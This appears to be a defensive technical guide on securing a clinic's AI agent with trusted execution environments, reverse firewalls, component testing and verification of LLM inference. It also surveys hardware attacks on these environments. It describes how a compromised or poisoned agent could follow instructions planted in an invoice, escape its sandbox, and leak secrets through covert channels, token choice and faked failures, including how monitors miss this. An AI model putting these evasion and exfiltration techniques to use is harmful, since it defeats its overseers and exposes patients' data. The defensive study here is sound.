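| What needs protection | Systems with a direct mechanism |
|---|---|
| Prompts and documents the agent reads | CMIF, TEEChat, Omega |
| The model and its standing instructions | TEESlice, TEEChat, Omega |
| The agent's memory | CAEC |
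| Tool calls | Omega, AttestMCP |
| Proof that reports and results are recent | None |
| Side channels, such as timing | None |

Most of this work protects a single exchange with a model. Only Omega, a runtime for agents on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, covers both the model and its tool calls, but it protects memory only partly. CAEC gives cooperating virtual machines on Arm hardware a shared memory that the host cannot read, but it does not protect prompts or tool calls. None of the seven protects the clinic's whole agent on its own.

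### Why one protected machine is not enough

Suppose the clinic runs its agent and the gateway that holds its credentials inside one protected virtual machine. The hosting company can read neither, but the agent can still follow the instruction in the invoice. If the agent then breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the operating system, it can read the gateway's credentials, switch off its rules and rewrite its log. The hardware still keeps the hosting company from seeing inside the machine, which now helps the attacker.

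Airlock, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent and the rules in two separate protected machines. The agent's machine holds the agent, its tools and any helper agents. The Airlock machine holds the owner's policy, the real credentials and the log. Modified firmware lets the agent's machine share memory only with the Airlock machine and never with the host, so all its files and network connections have to go through the Airlock machine. If the agent wants to send an invoice query to a supplier, the request takes this route:

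1. The agent opens a connection, using a fake credential, and the request passes through the shared memory to the Airlock machine.
2. The Airlock machine checks the destination and the type of request against the policy.
3. It writes a record of the connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service whose entries nobody can change or delete, and waits for a signed receipt.
4. It opens the connection itself, replaces the fake credential with the real one and passes the data on.

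Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the agent's machine completely, including its operating system, and may be working with the host. Against this attacker they give four guarantees:

- The policy still applies to every file and network request that passes through the Airlock machine.
- The agent cannot read the real credentials, and the Airlock machine uses them only for requests that the policy allows.
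- The host cannot read or alter the data that the two machines exchange, or pose as either of them.
- The agent cannot stop or change the log.

If the attacker also takes over the Airlock machine, only the past log survives. Each new encrypted web connection waits for its receipt, so all of them are recorded. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and domain-name lookups do not wait, so the attacker could erase the last few seconds of their records. When nothing happens, the Airlock machine still writes an entry every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

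The clinic has to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a Linux kernel. That software handles requests that the agent controls, so one exploitable bug there would let an attacker bypass the clinic's policy and take its credentials. The clinic must also choose the right policy. Airlock does not guarantee protection against physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, denial of service or misuse of permitted services. The clinic would run its outgoing mail gateway inside the Airlock machine to limit what permitted messages can carry.

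### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each with the open-source agent OpenClaw and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model. An average task took 85.7 seconds with everything in one protected machine and 91.4 seconds with two. Writing the log to the outside ledger raised this to 95.0 seconds, 11% more than with one machine. The ledger's delay comes mainly from waiting for receipts, which added about a quarter of a second to each new connection.

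Waiting for the model took up more than 70% of the time in both set-ups, which masks much of the slowdown from the second machine. Local work alone took a third longer with two machines. Large transfers between the machines ran 51% to 70% slower than between two programs in one machine. File operations slowed by at most 14%, except that small writes took 2.5 times as long when each had to reach the disk before the next could start. The number of steps varied from run to run, and tasks that mostly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, so the overall slowdown of 7% from the second machine is a rough figure. The evaluation did not measure whether the agent's answers were right.

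Processors with Arm CCA were not yet on sale, so the researchers measured the design's overhead on a small development board that imitates the feature in software. They expect lower overhead on real hardware. Moving the design to Intel or AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation. The clinic could rent two ordinary protected machines today and connect them through an encrypted channel. This would keep its credentials out of the agent's reach, but nothing in the firmware would stop the agent's machine from passing data straight to the host.

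### Running the model on a protected graphics processor

In the Airlock tests, each call to the model sent the agent's context outside both protected machines, to OpenAI. If the clinic wants no outside company to see its diagnoses, it has to run an open model itself, and a model of useful size needs a graphics processor.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypt prompts, replies and model weights. The encryption covers the main processor, the link to the graphics processor, the graphics processor's memory and the links between graphics processors. Forough and colleagues cite tests of NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor in which the confidential computing mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, and by less when the H100 handled many requests together.

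Some designs save more time by shielding only the most sensitive parts of a model and leaving the rest on an unprotected graphics processor. A common shortcut in these designs is to reuse secret values computed in advance. In 2026, Forough and colleagues reported an attack on this shortcut that recovered the weights of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes.

Sharing a graphics processor with other customers creates further leaks. An earlier flaw, LeftoverLocals, let one customer read data that another customer's model had left in shared graphics memory and reconstruct whole conversations from it. *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrated a subtler leak between customers on separate hardware partitions of one graphics processor. By watching how the processor moved data in and out of its memory, an attacker could tell which kind of program another customer was running about 90% of the time, and could estimate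 the length of a language model's text to within about five tokens on average.

Two programs that cooperate across the partitions could also send each other 8,100 bits a second, with 4% of them wrong. A compromised agent could pass a 256-bit key to its neighbour this way in a fraction of a second, and a gateway that allows 800 bits a day would not detect it. The study did not test confidential computing mode, so it does not show that the mode fails. The clinic can avoid this risk by renting a whole graphics processor.

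### What the host can still observe

The host cannot read a protected machine's messages, but it can see that they exist. Forough and colleagues list what the host may learn from this traffic, including which tool the agent called, when it delegated work, how many rounds a task took and how often it searched its records. If the clinic's server connects to a cancer hospital minutes after a particular patient's appointment, the host can guess the diagnosis. Making messages the same size and sending them at fixed times obscures these patterns, but the host can still see the destination unless the messages go through a relay elsewhere.

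Some leaks come from the processor itself. AMD describes an attack called PowerHooK, in which a hypervisor recovers parts of an encryption key by reading the processor's power measurements while a protected machine encrypts data. AMD replied that the attack exploits vulnerabilities that were already known.

A compromised agent that cooperates with the host has more ways to leak data. In Airlock, the host still handles the agent's reads and writes to the settings of its virtual devices. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could encode data in these settings, in the timing of its reads and writes, or in how heavily it uses hardware it shares with other programs. Airlock reduces the number of such channels but does not limit how much data they can carry. The clinic's daily leakage budget therefore holds against an attacker who sees only the gateway's messages, but not against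 one who also runs the server.

### Detecting state from an earlier copy

A TEE does not stop the host from restoring an old copy of the disk and rerunning the agent from it. Suppose the Airlock machine stores the day's payment total and a list of the payment approvals it has used. The host could shut the machine down, restore yesterday's copy of the disk and restart the machine, which would then accept a second time any approvals used since that copy was made.

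A hardware counter that the host cannot reset prevents this in four steps:

1. The program stores a number with its saved state, and the counter holds the same number.
2. When something changes, the program saves the new state with the next number and then raises the counter by one.
3. Only then does it let the payment out.
4. When it restarts, it refuses any saved state whose number is lower than the counter's.

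If the machine crashes after saving the state but before raising the counter, the host can restore either the new copy or the previous one. Neither helps an attacker, because the program has not yet sent the payment. If the program sent the payment first, the host could cut the power right after that and make the machine send it again.

The machine can also use an outside ledger to detect an old copy of its disk. ShieldFS, a file system that Abdollahi and colleagues adapted to Airlock in a prototype, computes a short fingerprint of the whole disk at each save and waits until the ledger has recorded it. When the machine next opens the disk, an old copy's fingerprint does not match the latest entry. The ledger should also accept only one successor to each state, because otherwise the host could start two machines from the same valid disk and run them side by side.

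This moves some of the clinic's trust to the ledger's operator, who must keep the entries in order and always show the latest one. It also adds a delay, but Azure Confidential Ledger's median response time was 213 milliseconds, which a clinic that pays a few dozen invoices a day would not notice. The agent also has to stop if the ledger is unreachable.

### Attacks through the memory modules

Counters and ledgers protect saved state, but an attacker who can reach the server's memory modules can attack a running machine. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically so that they can cover large amounts of it quickly. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block as long as the key stays the same (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Suppose the agent's program copies each patient's yes-or-no diagnosis into the same otherwise unchanged block of memory. An attacker who records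 the memory traffic sees one of two encrypted values for each patient, and can work out every diagnosis after learning one.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to steal keys. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine that certifies the keys used to sign attestation reports, which allowed them to sign any report. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel's check gave its highest trust rating to a forged report with nonsensical measurements.

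The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from someone else's computer, and ran AI workloads with no protection. On an AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though AMD's option for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was turned on. If the clinic kept its payment key in an ordinary protected machine, this attack could expose it.

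*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the processor's inability to check whether encrypted memory is current. Its interposer silently discards chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading old data that still decrypts correctly. This is the rollback problem in live memory, where no counter protects against it. On Intel TDX, the attack let the researchers read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation report. Its effect on AMD's design was more limited.

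### Attacks through software alone

Software attacks matter more than physical ones for a clinic that rents its server, because an intruder can carry them out remotely. In January 2026, a German research team disclosed StackWarp, which let a malicious host disturb a calculation inside an AMD-protected machine. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), one faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key.

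Two attacks from ETH Zurich work while the protection is still starting up. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) makes AMD's security co-processor set up the protection incorrectly, which lets an attacker read and write anywhere in a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation report. *Mior* (2026) achieves the same result through a separate flaw that leaves part of the Reverse Map Table unprotected. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and writing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested one processor model and had modified the server's BIOS, the software that starts it up. AMD's design assumes that an attacker may modify the BIOS.

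Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from data that a protected machine had left behind in the processor. The researchers altered the test machine so that it paused at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could pause it there by running it one step at a time.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an AMD Milan processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports. An attacker with that secret can also derive the signing keys for newer firmware versions, making an outdated machine look fully patched.

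### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products protect against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel took the same position. Both companies responded the same way to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. AMD has released fixes for StackWarp, Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall, but the fixes reach servers in stages.

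| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Access to the memory modules, and equipment costing under $1,000 | None planned |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Processor updates in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's software | Firmware update |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the host's software, and a brief visit to install a board costing under $200 | No simple software patch |
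| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | Firmware dated 12 August; server makers due to receive their version in December |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Processor update dated 12 August; server makers due to receive their version in November |

Researchers carried out all of these attacks in laboratories, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in practice. But the cost of these attacks has fallen sharply. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of tapping a server's memory at about $170,000.

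The clinic can set its checking program to reject any machine whose report shows firmware older than the latest fix. This should exclude a server that is still vulnerable to Mior, provided the processor itself signs the report. It doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a key from a fully updated machine, because that attacker can write any version number into the report.

### Checking who looks after the machine

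Because nobody can patch the physical attacks, Sakurai proposes checking who manages the server. A data centre's operator signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the customer's checking program compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. An attacker who has tampered with a server at home cannot pass it off as one in the data centre, even with stolen attestation keys, because the processor maker's certificates tie those keys to a different processor. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each works only on that company's processors, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers.

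The certificate helps the clinic only if the hosting company guards its building and its staff do not attack the server. With the certificate, a TEE protects the clinic well against an intruder who gets into the company's management systems, as long as the company installs updates promptly. The TEE protects the clinic much less against the company itself, because its employees can open the server's case.

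The clinic should therefore decide in advance what a broken TEE may expose. If each session holds only one patient's record, an attacker who breaks the protection for an hour sees only the records the agent opened in that hour. The clinic can also keep the payment key split among its three signers and run the signers that need rented servers at different companies, using a mix of Intel and AMD processors. A flaw like Mior would then expose only the AMD signer's share, and the attacker would still need a second share.

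## When the agent's own computations are subverted

A TEE doesn't protect the clinic's signing key if a supplier altered the payment-signing library before the clinic installed it. The bank would accept every signature, but each one could leak information about the key to the supplier. This is a subverted computation, one whose output looks normal but carries secrets.

If N different outputs would all pass as correct, a subverted program can leak up to log2 N bits of a secret through which one it returns, by the 2^k bound. If only one output would pass, it reveals nothing beyond what the correct output already reveals.

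| Output | Free choice | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Schnorr signature on a given payment | A 256-bit random number | 256 bits |
| Encrypted message with a random starting value | A 128-bit starting value | 128 bits |
| Message with 0 to 255 bytes of padding | The length of the padding | 8 bits |
| One token from a model with 151,936 tokens to choose from | The token | 17.2 bits |
| Signature that has only one valid value | None | 0 bits |

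### Hidden messages in signatures and ciphertexts

Gustavus Simmons described the problem in the 1980s with a story about two prisoners, as Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz recount in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015). A warden reads everything the prisoners write to each other but lets them authenticate their messages, and they hide their escape plans in the authentication. Simmons found such subliminal channels in several signature schemes.

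Unlike Simmons's prisoners, who cooperate, the clinic doesn't know that its library is sending anything. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) credits Adam Young and Moti Yung with introducing this case in 1996 under the name kleptography. In a kleptographic attack, the altered program carries the attacker's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can read what leaks.

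Schnorr signatures show how this works. The clinic has a signing key x, and g is a public base number. Each signature uses a new random number r and consists of R = g^r and z = r + c·x, where c is a hash of R and the payment. The supplier keeps a private key y and builds Y = g^y into the library.

1. For the first payment, the library picks r1 honestly, so the signature contains R1 = g^r1.
2. For the second payment, it computes r2 as a hash of Y^r1 instead of picking it.
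3. The supplier records both signatures and computes R1^y. This equals Y^r1, because both are g^(r1·y), so hashing it gives r2.
4. The supplier computes the signing key as x = (z2 − r2)/c2.

Both signatures are valid. Without y, nobody can feasibly tell r2 from a random number, given the standard assumptions behind Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A researcher who reverse-engineers the library finds Y but not y, so they still cannot recover other victims' keys. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST has since withdrawn, as an example of a mechanism that could contain such a backdoor.

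If the clinic sends its signatures to the bank over an encrypted connection, the supplier may never see them. But the encryption software may be subverted too. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies algorithm-substitution attacks, in which an attacker replaces an encryption program with one that contains the attacker's own key. Many encryption methods send a random starting value unencrypted with each message. In the simplest attack, the altered program replaces this value with the user's key, encrypted under the attacker's key. The attacker can then recover the user's key from a single message, and the value looks random even to a user who knows their own key.

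A second attack works when the scheme hides its random numbers. The altered program repeatedly encrypts the message with new random numbers until a function keyed by the attacker maps the ciphertext to the next bit of the user's key. This takes two tries on average and leaks one bit per message, so a 256-bit key leaks over 256 messages. Pandey and colleagues' altered sender did the same with ordinary sentences. Leaking eight bits per message would take 256 tries on average, and 40 bits would take about a trillion. The attack can therefore use only a small part of the capacity in the table, but it is very hard to notice. For a scheme that draws each random number from d values, Bellare and colleagues prove that the chance of detection after q messages is at most about q/2^d. Seven random bits, which give d = 128, are enough to hide the attack. *Mass-surveillance without the State* (Bellare,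 Jaeger and Kane, 2015) extended such attacks to every randomised symmetric scheme and removed the need for the altered program to keep count of the bits it has sent.

The clinic can't solve this by reading its outgoing messages. *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (Horel, Park and colleagues, 2018) proves that two citizens who have never met can exchange hidden messages even if the government chooses everybody's encryption scheme, holds all the keys and reads all the messages. This works, provided the scheme is secure against outsiders, because each sender chooses the random numbers used in encryption. A gateway that decrypts the agent's mail, approves the text and forwards the agent's own ciphertext is in the same position as that government, so it should instead take plain text from the agent and do the encryption itself.

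### Outputs with one valid value

A scheme has unique ciphertexts if the recipient's program accepts only one ciphertext for a given key, message and position in the sequence. Bellare and colleagues proved that if a subverted version of such a scheme always produces ciphertexts that decrypt correctly, the attacker gains exactly nothing from the subversion, because the program has to send the same ciphertext an honest program would. Widely used schemes such as GCM can be given this property if the two sides count messages instead of drawing random starting values.

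Some signature schemes, including BLS and RSA with fixed padding, also have only one valid signature per message and public key. If the clinic's bank accepted one of these schemes, its usual check of each payment would close the subliminal channel.

Deterministic signing does not stop a dishonest keystore from leaking its signing key. Many libraries compute the random number in a signature as a hash of the signing key and the message, so an honest library always signs the same message the same way. But the bank would also accept about 2^256 other signatures on that message, and it can't recompute the hash without the key. A dishonest maker of hardware keystores could instead derive the number from the message and a key of its own. The keystore would still return the same signature whenever the clinic repeated a request, so it would pass a test for determinism, but the maker could compute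 the signing key from any one signature. Detecting this requires the signing key, which the keystore is designed never to reveal. The clinic could load one key into keystores from two makers and compare their signatures, but the key would then have to exist outside the hardware at least once.

The proof for unique ciphertexts depends heavily on the condition that subverted ciphertexts always decrypt correctly. Suppose a library behaves perfectly unless the message is a particular 128-bit string, in which case it attaches the user's key to the ciphertext. That one ciphertext fails to decrypt, so the theorem does not cover this library. A user who tried a million test messages would have about three chances in 10^33 of hitting the trigger. This attack works against any practical encryption scheme, deterministic or not, so no practical scheme could meet a definition that allowed even such a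 tiny chance of decryption failure. AI agents are good targets for this attack because they routinely process text from strangers. For example, a supplier could put the trigger in an invoice that the agent encrypts and passes on.

A more useful definition requires that a checker with the user's key and a record of the messages and ciphertexts can detect any subversion that leaks something. Unique ciphertexts make this possible because the checker can decrypt each ciphertext with a clean program, or encrypt the message again, and look for a difference. The clinic has to run the check continually, since a test before installation would miss the trigger. If the gateway checks each ciphertext before releasing it, the one that contains the key never leaves.

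Unique outputs do not protect the clinic if the program that generated the key was subverted, because the supplier may then know the key from the start. The program that decrypts incoming messages is another target. *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, by Armour and Poettering, describes a new class of substitution attacks on schemes that earlier work had considered resistant. A decrypting program sends no ciphertext, but whoever wrote a message can often tell whether the program accepted it, so a subverted program can leak information through which messages it accepts or rejects.

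An attacker may also combine a subverted program with key theft. Colombo and Vizár (2025), in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, point out that earlier results covered the two threats only separately. The clinic's 64-gigabyte backup key is vulnerable even to a subverted backup program alone, because the program can encrypt last night's short key for the attacker and use the random value R in tonight's backup to send it.

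### Reverse firewalls

When a protocol needs random numbers, a separate machine can replace the ones that the agent's machine chose. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz call such a machine a reverse firewall. It sits between the owner's computer and the network and may change every message in either direction, but it holds none of the owner's secrets. They require three properties:

- **Functionality.** If the owner's computer works correctly, the protocol still does its job with the firewall in place, even with several firewalls in a row.
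- **Security.** Whatever the owner's computer does, the protocol with the firewall is as secure as a correct implementation would be.
- **Resistance to exfiltration.** Whatever the owner's computer does, it cannot leak information through the firewall.

A game defines the last property. The attacker writes a tampered program, and a coin flip decides whether the firewall stands in front of that program or an honest one. The firewall has the property if no feasible attacker who watches the traffic can tell which program is behind it. The attacker then cannot even learn whether the computer is compromised.

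ElGamal encryption allows this neatly. The recipient has a private key a and publishes h = g^a. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r and sends the pair (g^r, h^r·m). The recipient raises the first number to the power a, which gives h^r, and divides the second number by it. The firewall picks its own random s, multiplies the first number by g^s and the second by h^s, and forwards

(g^(r+s), h^(r+s)·m)

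This is another valid encryption of m, and the firewall needed only the public key to make it. Whatever r the sender chose, r + s is uniformly random because s is.

For example, let the arithmetic be modulo 23, with g = 2, a = 3, h = 8 and the message 13. With r = 5, the program sends (9, 1). Suppose it chose r to make the first number odd, as a signal that a patient is ill. The firewall picks s = 4, multiplies the two numbers by 16 and 2 respectively, and forwards (6, 2). The recipient computes 6^3 = 9 and divides 2 by 9 to get 13, the original message. The first number is now even because of the firewall's choice of s, so an attacker learns nothing about the patient from it.

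The firewall must also check that both numbers belong to the right group, here the powers of 2 modulo 23, which make up only 11 of the 22 non-zero values. If the program sends 14, which is not in the group, multiplying it by any power of 2 gives another number outside the group. Anyone can test for that, so one bit would get through.

A re-randomised ciphertext protects the clinic against eavesdroppers but not against the recipient, who decrypts whatever message m the program chose. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz explain, using commitment schemes as their example, that if a protocol is meant to let one side send a message of its choice, no firewall can keep the protocol working and also stop the sender from leaking to the receiver. A reverse firewall can therefore remove data hidden in the encryption of a referral letter, but not data hidden in the letter's wording. Their model also leaves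 out timing, so a real firewall has to forward messages on a fixed schedule, as the clinic's gateway already does.

Triggers need a separate defence because a tampered program could behave correctly until it receives a particular message from the attacker, then encode a secret in its reply. In one of their protocols, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz add a firewall that also re-randomises incoming messages, so the attacker's chosen message never reaches the program in its original form.

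They show how to convert any protocol into one that a firewall can protect against eavesdroppers, but the other side has to run the converted version, and a bank will not change its protocol for one clinic. For payments, the clinic's two-of-three signing gives similar protection if the server has to commit to its random number before seeing the co-signer's. An honest co-signer's number then makes the sum in each signature uniformly random. The server could still abandon signatures and retry to get a random part that encodes the bits it wants to leak. With 16 attempts it can hide up to about 4 bits in the completed signature, so the co-signer should limit failed attempts.

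### Testing a program in parts

A reverse firewall has to process every message. Russell and colleagues instead use a watchdog, a tester that feeds inputs to a program and compares the results with the specification. Testing a whole randomised program this way achieves little, because well-made subverted output looks just like honest output. They split the program into components that the watchdog tests separately. A small trusted part then assembles the components' outputs using only simple operations, such as combining and comparing strings.

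A component that makes no random choices has one correct output for each input. If it gives a wrong output for one input in 100,000, a million random tests will almost certainly reveal the fault. If it errs on one input in a billion, it will probably pass, but it will also almost never misbehave in use, provided its real inputs are as random as the test inputs. The trusted part can make them random. To encrypt an invoice, it draws a random string as long as the invoice, has the component encrypt the string, combines the invoice with the string bit by bit, and sends both results. The recipient decrypts the string and uses it to recover the invoice. The component never handles the invoice, so a supplier cannot use the invoice to deliver a trigger.

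Random numbers need a different treatment. A subverted generator can draw numbers until one encodes the next bit of a secret. If the program hashes together the outputs of two generators that cannot communicate, neither can control the result, because neither has access to the other's output.

The generators must also have no memory between uses. A generator with a hidden counter could output a sequence that its supplier can predict and still pass every statistical test. Without memory, a generator has to use real randomness, or its outputs will start to repeat. A generator with only 2^40 possible outputs would typically repeat after about a million draws, and a watchdog can look for such repeats. The clinic can make this attack harder by buying the two generators from different suppliers.

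Schemes differ in how often the watchdog must run. Chow, Russell and colleagues, in *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite*, built signature schemes that need only one round of testing before use, whereas earlier schemes essentially relied on active re-randomisation or a watchdog that collected every message. Russell, Tang and colleagues, in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, developed encryption for the same setting without the trusted components or other limits on the attacker that earlier results had needed. All of this work assumes that the clinic can keep the components apart, which fails if a compromised runtime can pass data between them.

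### Recomputing a model's replies

A language model's replies also involve chance, because at each step the model gives every token a probability and the software running the model draws one at random using those probabilities. An attacker who controls that software can instead pick tokens that encode a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who does this to steal the model, by hiding its weights in ordinary replies to customers.

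Their defence makes the random choice of each token checkable. Inference software normally computes its random numbers from a short starting value, the seed. If the seed is on record, only one token should be correct at each step, and a second computer with the same model can work out which. A trusted log records each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate verification server recomputes a random selection of the replies. The server already has the full reply, so it can check all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. It can also run simple, slow software that is easier to secure.

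In practice, more than one token can be correct. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with how many requests the processor handles at once. The verification server therefore has to allow for rounding errors. One common sampling method adds noise computed from the seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The server reproduces the noise and estimates whether rounding errors could have given the reported token the highest total. It accepts the token if its total is close to the highest and flags it if the total is far below.

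If the server would accept A_t different tokens at step t, a reply can carry at most the sum of log2 A_t bits over all its steps. This limit holds for any attack that passes the server's check, because it depends only on how many tokens the server would accept at each step.

For one model, the scoring gave about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. If a token fails the first test but is among the model's top few choices, the server marks it as suspicious. With a cut-off of eight choices, such a token carries at most 3 bits. A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous and could carry the full 17.2 bits.

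A test of four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters used 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice among acceptable tokens left an attacker less than 0.5% of an unchecked reply's capacity to carry stolen data, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. On a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

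The abstract gives the false alarm rate as below 10^-2, or 1%, but the list of contributions gives it as 10^-2 percent, a hundred times lower. For 300-token letters, the first rate would mean up to three false alarms per letter, and the second about one in every 33 letters. A clinic that holds flagged letters for review could tolerate only the second rate.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower rate and converts it to about 0.1 bits per token. The paper applies this to a cluster of 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. An attacker who controlled all of the cluster's output could still send out 40 million bits a second and steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. The check slows the theft by the same factor regardless of how much text the service sends, but the added delay is shorter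 when the service sends more.

Rinberg and colleagues also give tighter bounds for a receiver who does not know the seed. They estimate that about 2% of tokens have a second acceptable alternative. If the server's software has time to try only a limited number of alternatives, one theorem gives a bound of slightly more than 0.02 bits per token. They present another theorem, with stricter conditions, as giving a still tighter bound, but its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token at the same values. A builder should not rely on that formula without correcting it.

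### What the check assumes

All of these figures assume that the attacker has no route out except the replies, not even their timing. Rinberg and colleagues list five further conditions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly.
- The log records every message that leaves, exactly as it left.
- The attacker cannot predict or influence which replies the server will check.
- The verification server does not itself leak the model.
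- The attacker cannot choose or influence the random numbers.

The paper is inconsistent about the last condition. Outside users can choose the seeds in its threat model but not in its appendix, and a builder should follow the appendix. If the server's software can try many seeds and pick which reply to send, it can hide a message in its choice of seed, and every token will still pass the check. The clinic's gateway should therefore issue one seed per request and limit retries.

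Checking a random selection of replies works when the secret is large, because a thief who wants a terabyte has to hide data in a great many replies. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of replies carry hidden data, checking 460 of them gives a 99% chance of including at least one. But a single letter can leak a diagnosis, and a gateway that checks a tenth of the clinic's letters would miss it nine times out of ten, so the clinic has to check every letter before it goes out.

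Even then, the tolerance for rounding errors matters. The table shows the most information a 300-token referral letter could carry. The rates for GPT-4o mini and Llama come from a test by Rinberg and colleagues, who sent each model the same prompt with the same seed about a thousand times and counted how often the replies diverged. These two rows assume the check accepts only tokens that honest runs produce.

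| Setting | Bits per token | Bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 17.2 | about 5,200 |
| The check on Qwen3-30B-A3B | up to about 0.1 | up to about 30 |
| GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, where about 5% of positions had two continuations | about 0.05 | about 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own machine, where 0.2% of positions had more than one | about 0.002 | about 0.6 |
| Exactly reproducible inference | 0 | 0 |

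A check that protects a terabyte of weights for months could thus let an agent leak a patient's whole identity number, 29.9 bits, in one letter. The figures are also averages over ordinary text, and Rinberg and colleagues concede that an attacker may find prompts for which the model has many more acceptable continuations.

Exact reproduction removes the problem, and it has become more practical. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same. They add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software whose results don't depend on the number of simultaneous requests, apparently with little loss of speed. A clinic that runs its own open model could process one letter at a time and release only letters that a second machine reproduces exactly. This would double the hardware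 it needs but not slow the work much. A clinic that buys access to a commercial model can't do this because it doesn't have the weights.

The attacker can also leak information by faking failures. If the inference software pretends to crash partway through a 300-token letter, the point where it stops can carry about 8 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faked hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day out of their large cluster. The gateway can prevent most of this by releasing only complete letters, so that the attacker can choose only whether a letter is sent.

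### Poisoned weights

Recomputation shows that a reply is what the model would have produced, so if a supplier poisoned the model's weights before the clinic installed them, the verification server reproduces the poisoned reply and approves it. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

Recomputing an agent's output on a second machine does not detect a poisoned model. If the model signals a patient's illness through the delivery day it requests, as in the earlier example, and writes "Tuesday", the second machine also writes "Tuesday" because it uses the same weights, prompt and seed. Fixing the seed helps the attacker by removing randomness that might have blurred the signal. Attestation accepts the poisoned model too. Recomputation also passes an unpoisoned model that follows an instruction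 hidden in an invoice, since the instruction is part of the recorded prompt.

Only limits on what the agent reads and how much it can output still work here. If the agent can only choose one of the gateway's 16 fixed texts, each choice carries at most 4 bits, whatever the weights contain. A referral letter is harder to limit because the hospital needs details, but the clinic can turn most of it into a form. A form with 1,024 diagnosis codes, four levels of urgency and eight departments carries at most 15 bits, while a free-text letter of 300 tokens can carry about 5,200. The hospital is supposed to learn most of those 15 bits.

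For choices from a fixed list, the clinic can also run a second model from an unrelated supplier and send the form only if both models make the same choice. A poisoned model then can't get a form sent unless the clean model chose the same one. It can still deliberately cause a mismatch, and someone who notices the delay learns up to one bit. This comparison doesn't work for free text, because two clean models would almost never write the same letter. It also fails if both suppliers built on the same poisoned model or trained on the same poisoned data.

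### If the firewall is subverted too

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz don't treat the reverse firewall as a trusted party. If the clinic's own software is honest, a subverted firewall can do no more than an attacker on the network, which the protocol must already withstand. If the software is subverted, one honest firewall among several is enough, wherever it sits in the row. A subverted firewall further out sees only messages that the honest one has already re-randomised, and the honest one removes anything that a subverted firewall closer to the agent puts into a message. The firewalls should come from different suppliers, because one poisoned library used in all of them could subvert them all.

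If the gateway releases a letter only when every verification server approves it, one honest server is enough to block any letter that fails the check. However, a subverted server can refuse honest letters, and each refusal that an outsider notices can leak up to one bit. The gateway should therefore accept only a yes or no from each server and stop for investigation after a few refusals.

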